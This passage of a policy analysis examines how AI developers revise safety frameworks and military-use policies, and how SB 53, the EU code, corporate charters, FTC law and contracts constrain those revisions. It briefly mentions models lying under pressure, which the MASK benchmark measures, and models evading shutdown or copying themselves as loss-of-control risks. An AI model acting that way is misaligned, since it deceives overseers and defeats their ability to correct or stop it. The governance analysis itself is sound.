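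The change to "deploy with mitigations" is reasonable for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw the model if the protections fail. It is risky for published model weights, on which Meta built its reputation, unless the mitigations survive deliberate tampering. Meta cannot recall weights once it has published them, and users can remove their safeguards.

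Meta added many commitments in the same revision, but they do not replace the old instruction, because even with a better risk assessment, the company still decides whether to release the model.

### xAI: more numbers, but doubtful ones

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models and promised an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline and released the new text in August. Without a changelog, it has given no public reason for most of its changes.

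The August version was more specific than the draft. In it, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, it set a maximum lying rate of 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. These numbers made the framework easier to check, and in that respect the revision strengthened it.

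The second number is hard to defend as a safety limit, though, and its exactness can make the commitment look firmer than it is. A model could lie in 49% of the tests and still meet the limit. MASK also does not test whether a model would try to evade shutdown or copy itself, so even a perfect score would leave the main danger largely unexamined.

xAI's approach to stopping also differs from a pause commitment. In August 2025 it said it would temporarily shut down a system if continuing to run it would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. This covers a model already in use, and xAI decides what is unjustifiable. It does not commit the company to stop training a model because the safeguards are late. xAI also weakened its promise of outside testing, as described earlier, so fewer people would be in a position to warn it.

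### Promises about military use

The same companies have also revised promises about who may use their models. These promises contained no capability thresholds, so no test result could explain the changes.

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed the prohibition on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to harm people, including by developing or using weapons. It described the new policy as clearer and more readable. The news site *The Intercept* noticed the deletion two days later. The change looks like a silent revision under the definition used earlier.

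OpenAI then explained that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It cited a project with DARPA, the US military's research agency, to protect critical software. OpenAI removed the whole prohibition, though it could reasonably have added an exception for such work. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

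In November 2024, Meta kept the ban on military, warfare and espionage uses in its Llama policy but exempted US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. It soon extended the exemption to some close allies. Meta argued that the success of American open models was in America's interest. Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an older Llama model, a use Meta called unauthorised. Because anyone can download the weights, the ban now mainly restrains companies that respect licence terms, and the exemption frees the military customers most likely to have respected them.

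The oldest and most prominent of these promises was Google's 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, published after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, the day it released version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The new principles call for human oversight and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

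Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the revision by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned red lines it had set for itself. The new principles still rule out some uses, such as weapons that violate international law. But an employee could cite the old list to object to a contract simply because it was for weapons, whereas under the new principles the employee would have to show that the weapon was unlawful or that Google's oversight of it was inadequate.

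## Laws, charters and contracts that give company promises legal force

A company can face a penalty for breaking a promise even if it is free to change that promise later. California and the European Union let companies decide most of what their safety frameworks say, but regulate how companies follow, change and describe them. Charters and contracts instead give someone else a say in whether a promise changes.

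### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the state text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the 10^26.

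Such a company must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. But the Act does not set a threshold or require a pause, so a company that rarely hires outside assessors could probably satisfy the item on assessors by describing when it does.

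The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Zhu points out that the Act does not define the term, so the company is the first to judge whether an edit counts.

Other duties give outsiders evidence to compare with the framework. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

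SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The Act does not specify whether a month of non-compliance is one violation or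 thirty. Unless a court counted many violations, the lawsuit itself would probably matter more to a company of that size than the penalty.

The attorney general also needs to learn of a violation before acting on it. A company's staff are the most likely source, and the Act bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the state.

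### The EU code and the fines behind it

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can show compliance through a code of practice. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter, published as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show compliance by other means.

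A signatory must include a changelog with every update to its framework, describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. It must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of the update being "confirmed". The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines an update as confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The five days therefore start at internal approval, even if the company publishes nothing.

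Signatories need only publish a summarised version of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the public can read the framework itself, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

Unlike SB 53, the code also limits what a revision can do. An updated framework must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is whatever developers of the models it covers accept as best. If all those developers weakened their safeguards, best practice might fall too, but the forefront of research would not necessarily fall. A company that lowered its standards alone would find the change harder to defend.

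Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if something, such as a serious incident, gives them reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must list and explain, in writing, each time the company did not follow its framework.

Breaking the code is not itself an offence, so the European Commission would have to establish a breach of the AI Act. A company that had ignored the code would have lost its simplest defence, though following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine on Anthropic in 2027 would depend on its 2026 revenue, and 3% of its revenue for the first nine months alone is about $1 billion. The Commission can also demand information,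 access to a model or the model's recall. It has had these powers only since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### A lower pass mark on a Monday

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and promised not to release a model unless its safeguards block 95% of harmful requests in a standard test. Its new model blocks 85%. On October 5, 2026, its board lowers the requirement to 80%, and the next day the company releases the model in California and Europe.

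| Date | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, October 5 | The company must comply with its framework | Approval starts the clock, and the update needs a changelog |
| Tuesday, October 6 | Model report due by the time of release | Full risk assessment due before release |
| Monday, October 12 | No deadline | Unredacted new text due at the AI Office |
| Wednesday, November 4 | New text and justification due on the company's website | No deadline |

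The Tuesday release is legally riskier than the 30-day period suggests. SB 53 requires the company to publish a framework and comply with it. If the website still shows 95% on Tuesday, the attorney general could argue that the company must follow that version until it posts another. The company would answer that the 30-day period clearly allows some changes to take effect before they are published. If the company told customers on Tuesday that it was following its published framework, it would also risk breaking the ban on misleading statements. A cautious company would post the new text before the release, which takes minutes.

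The European code might require a longer wait. A signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. This requirement appears in the measure on creating a framework but not in the one on updating it. If it also applies to updates, the company should have waited until October 19.

Even a company that met every deadline could do the following:

- lower the pass mark without asking anyone outside the company
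- give the public no warning before the change
- explain the revision in general terms, without listing each commitment it altered
- take the old version off its website

Nothing in SB 53 prevents the company from choosing 80% or 50%. The EU's AI Office could object that 80% falls short of the state of the art or leaves an unacceptable risk, but it might not receive the text until six days after the release.

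### Whether companies promise less when promises are enforceable

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes many precise promises faces more legal risk than one that makes a few vague ones. A careful lawyer would advise changing "will" to "may", or moving the firmest promises to a document the law does not cover.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory obligations. According to Zhu, the framework's first version dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and turned some other promises into recommendations for the industry, which do not bind Anthropic.

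If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic could argue that departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy does not breach the duty to comply. California could reply that the Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes both documents. The ban on misleading statements would apply either way. OpenAI might find it harder to argue that the law covers only one of its two documents, because the legal one relies on the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks.

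The timing fits the idea that companies promise less when their promises have legal force, but there are other explanations. Companies need a document that covers every subject on California's and Europe's lists, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pause commitment were unrelated to liability. Anthropic also moved its security audit commitments into the compliance document, which probably gives them more legal force. Its account of the revision did not mention this move.

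Zhu's data do not show companies weakening their promises more often since SB 53 took effect. Of the changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened, removed or relocated one in the three revisions with published accounts before January 2026, compared with 72% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, and companies may have begun preparing for the law before 2026. Counting revisions also misses promises that companies decided never to make.

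### A duty to list every changed commitment

Neither law requires a company to identify everything it changed, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. OpenAI's April 2025 changelog, for example, had twelve items but left out that the company's promise to enable outside research and government access had become discretionary. Zhu's proposal would have required OpenAI to list that change as a weakening.

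The proposal would take companies little work, since the people revising a framework already have both versions. Zhu adds that the AI Office receives every signatory's updates and could already calculate how much each company's changelog omits.

Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply only in form, for instance by publishing a markup that shows every edit but does not flag the important ones. Companies and regulators would also have to agree on what counts as one commitment and what makes a change material.

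Readers would also need the old text to check a changelog. The Frontier Compliance Framework's changelog covers four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so nobody outside the company can check the entries so far. Anthropic has promised to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update, which is slightly more than SB 53 requires. A duty to list changes would work much better if companies also had to keep old versions online.

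Neither duty would stop a company from weakening a promise. A list might make the incentive problem slightly worse, because the company would later have to report on each commitment it added. The benefit would come from employees, customers and legislators who read the list and objected.

### Who can change Anthropic's charter

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The listing brought in public investors who might want the company to put profit ahead of its safety promises, but gave them little power to make it do so.

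Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold a single Class F share through their own company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, although the founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors hold Class A shares and cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

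The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can remove the directors it elects but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trust cannot veto the Responsible Scaling Policy, but if the board weakened it, the trustees could replace four directors and ask the new board to restore it. This gives the trust real power, but using it would take time, and the company might release a model in the meantime.

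Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The 2026 prospectus gives that power mostly to insiders. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

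This arrangement protects the trust well against outside investors but poorly against the founders and staff. It should reassure anyone who fears that shareholders will force a reckless release, but it offers much less protection if the founders themselves come to see a safety promise as a mistake, which is how Anthropic's pause commitment ended. The same article describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

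The structure will change when most of the founders have left and the Class F share expires. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover. The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

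Those provisions exist because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce this balance if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so listing cut the minimum stake from about $22 billion to $2 million, or roughly 24,100 shares. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, but they would probably lose the suit, because directors meet the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that some reasonable person could approve. People outside the company who are harmed by an AI disaster cannot sue under these provisions unless they own enough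 stock.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so when the company reorganised in October 2025 it needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and gave both officials written undertakings, and in return they did not oppose the plan.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must instead weigh the two.

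OpenAI's management can revise the Preparedness Framework, but it cannot use the same process to abolish the committee's power to halt a release. The company promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so an official with authority to object should learn of any attempt to remove that power before it succeeds. The company's commitments specify who may stop a release, but not how dangerous a model has to be to justify stopping it.

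Their main weakness is that they depend on the committee's willingness to use its power. When OpenAI reorganised, the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, except for the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. If the committee never halts a release, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it found every model safe or was reluctant to confront colleagues. The attorneys general are also elected, and a successor might take less interest.

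### Laws against misleading the public

US consumer-protection law covered company promises long before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, so good faith is not a defence, although it can be under SB 53. States have similar laws.

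The FTC has used this power against companies that changed a written promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers and revised its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to existing customers' information was an unfair practice. Gateway settled, and could still change its policy for future customers, but the change did not release it from its promise to earlier ones.

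The analogy with safety frameworks is imperfect. Gateway's customers handed over their data relying on a promise about how it would be treated. Few people subscribe to a chatbot because its developer has promised to pause at a capability threshold, and the people most at risk from a broken promise may not be customers. A business that chose a developer for its security commitments would have a stronger complaint. SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty because the attorney general does not have to show that a false statement about catastrophic risk mattered to consumers.

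An FTC settlement can also bind a company to a promise it could otherwise revise. The agency's orders often last 20 years, and a company cannot amend one on its own. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it.

Since Anthropic listed its shares, investors can also complain of being misled. Buyers of newly listed shares can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, which gives lawyers a reason to keep promises out of it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. The warning would make it harder for shareholders to sue over a pause, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to one. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic plays down in the filing both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The cautious wording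 might simply reflect what investors wanted to hear.

### Contract terms and the Pentagon dispute

A company can write its safety rules into its customer contracts, so that a customer who ignores the rules breaches the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department tested such terms against an unusually powerful customer.

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The government normally uses these laws against suppliers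 it suspects of exposing its systems to sabotage or spying.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different interim decisions. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public position. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend Hegseth's action under the other law while it considered the case. Like any customer, the department could buy elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's restrictions. Neither court was deciding whether those restrictions were wise or whether the department had to accept them.

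Anthropic wanted to keep its safety promise, but its government customer wanted it removed. Most threats to such promises come from the company that made them. The contract gave Anthropic grounds to refuse, and its best defence against punishment for refusing was the First Amendment, which developers are more often expected to use against safety rules. Few companies would risk so much government business to test that defence.

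Federal contracts can also weaken SB 53. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal contract required a developer to remove a safeguard promised in its framework, California probably could not penalise the developer for removing it. The Act also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

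### An early allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework required those safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

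The case shows how much the wording matters when a company writes the rule it must obey. If the sentence was ambiguous, OpenAI could defend itself against a charge of misleading the public by arguing that its reading was reasonable and made in good faith. The Act provides no such defence for breaking the framework itself. OpenAI could also avoid the problem for its next model by rewriting the sentence to match its reading and giving a justification.

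The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. His office said it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Act also exempts incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. From January 2027, California must publish annual reports on incidents and employees' complaints, but these will be anonymised, so readers will not learn which company the employees worked for.
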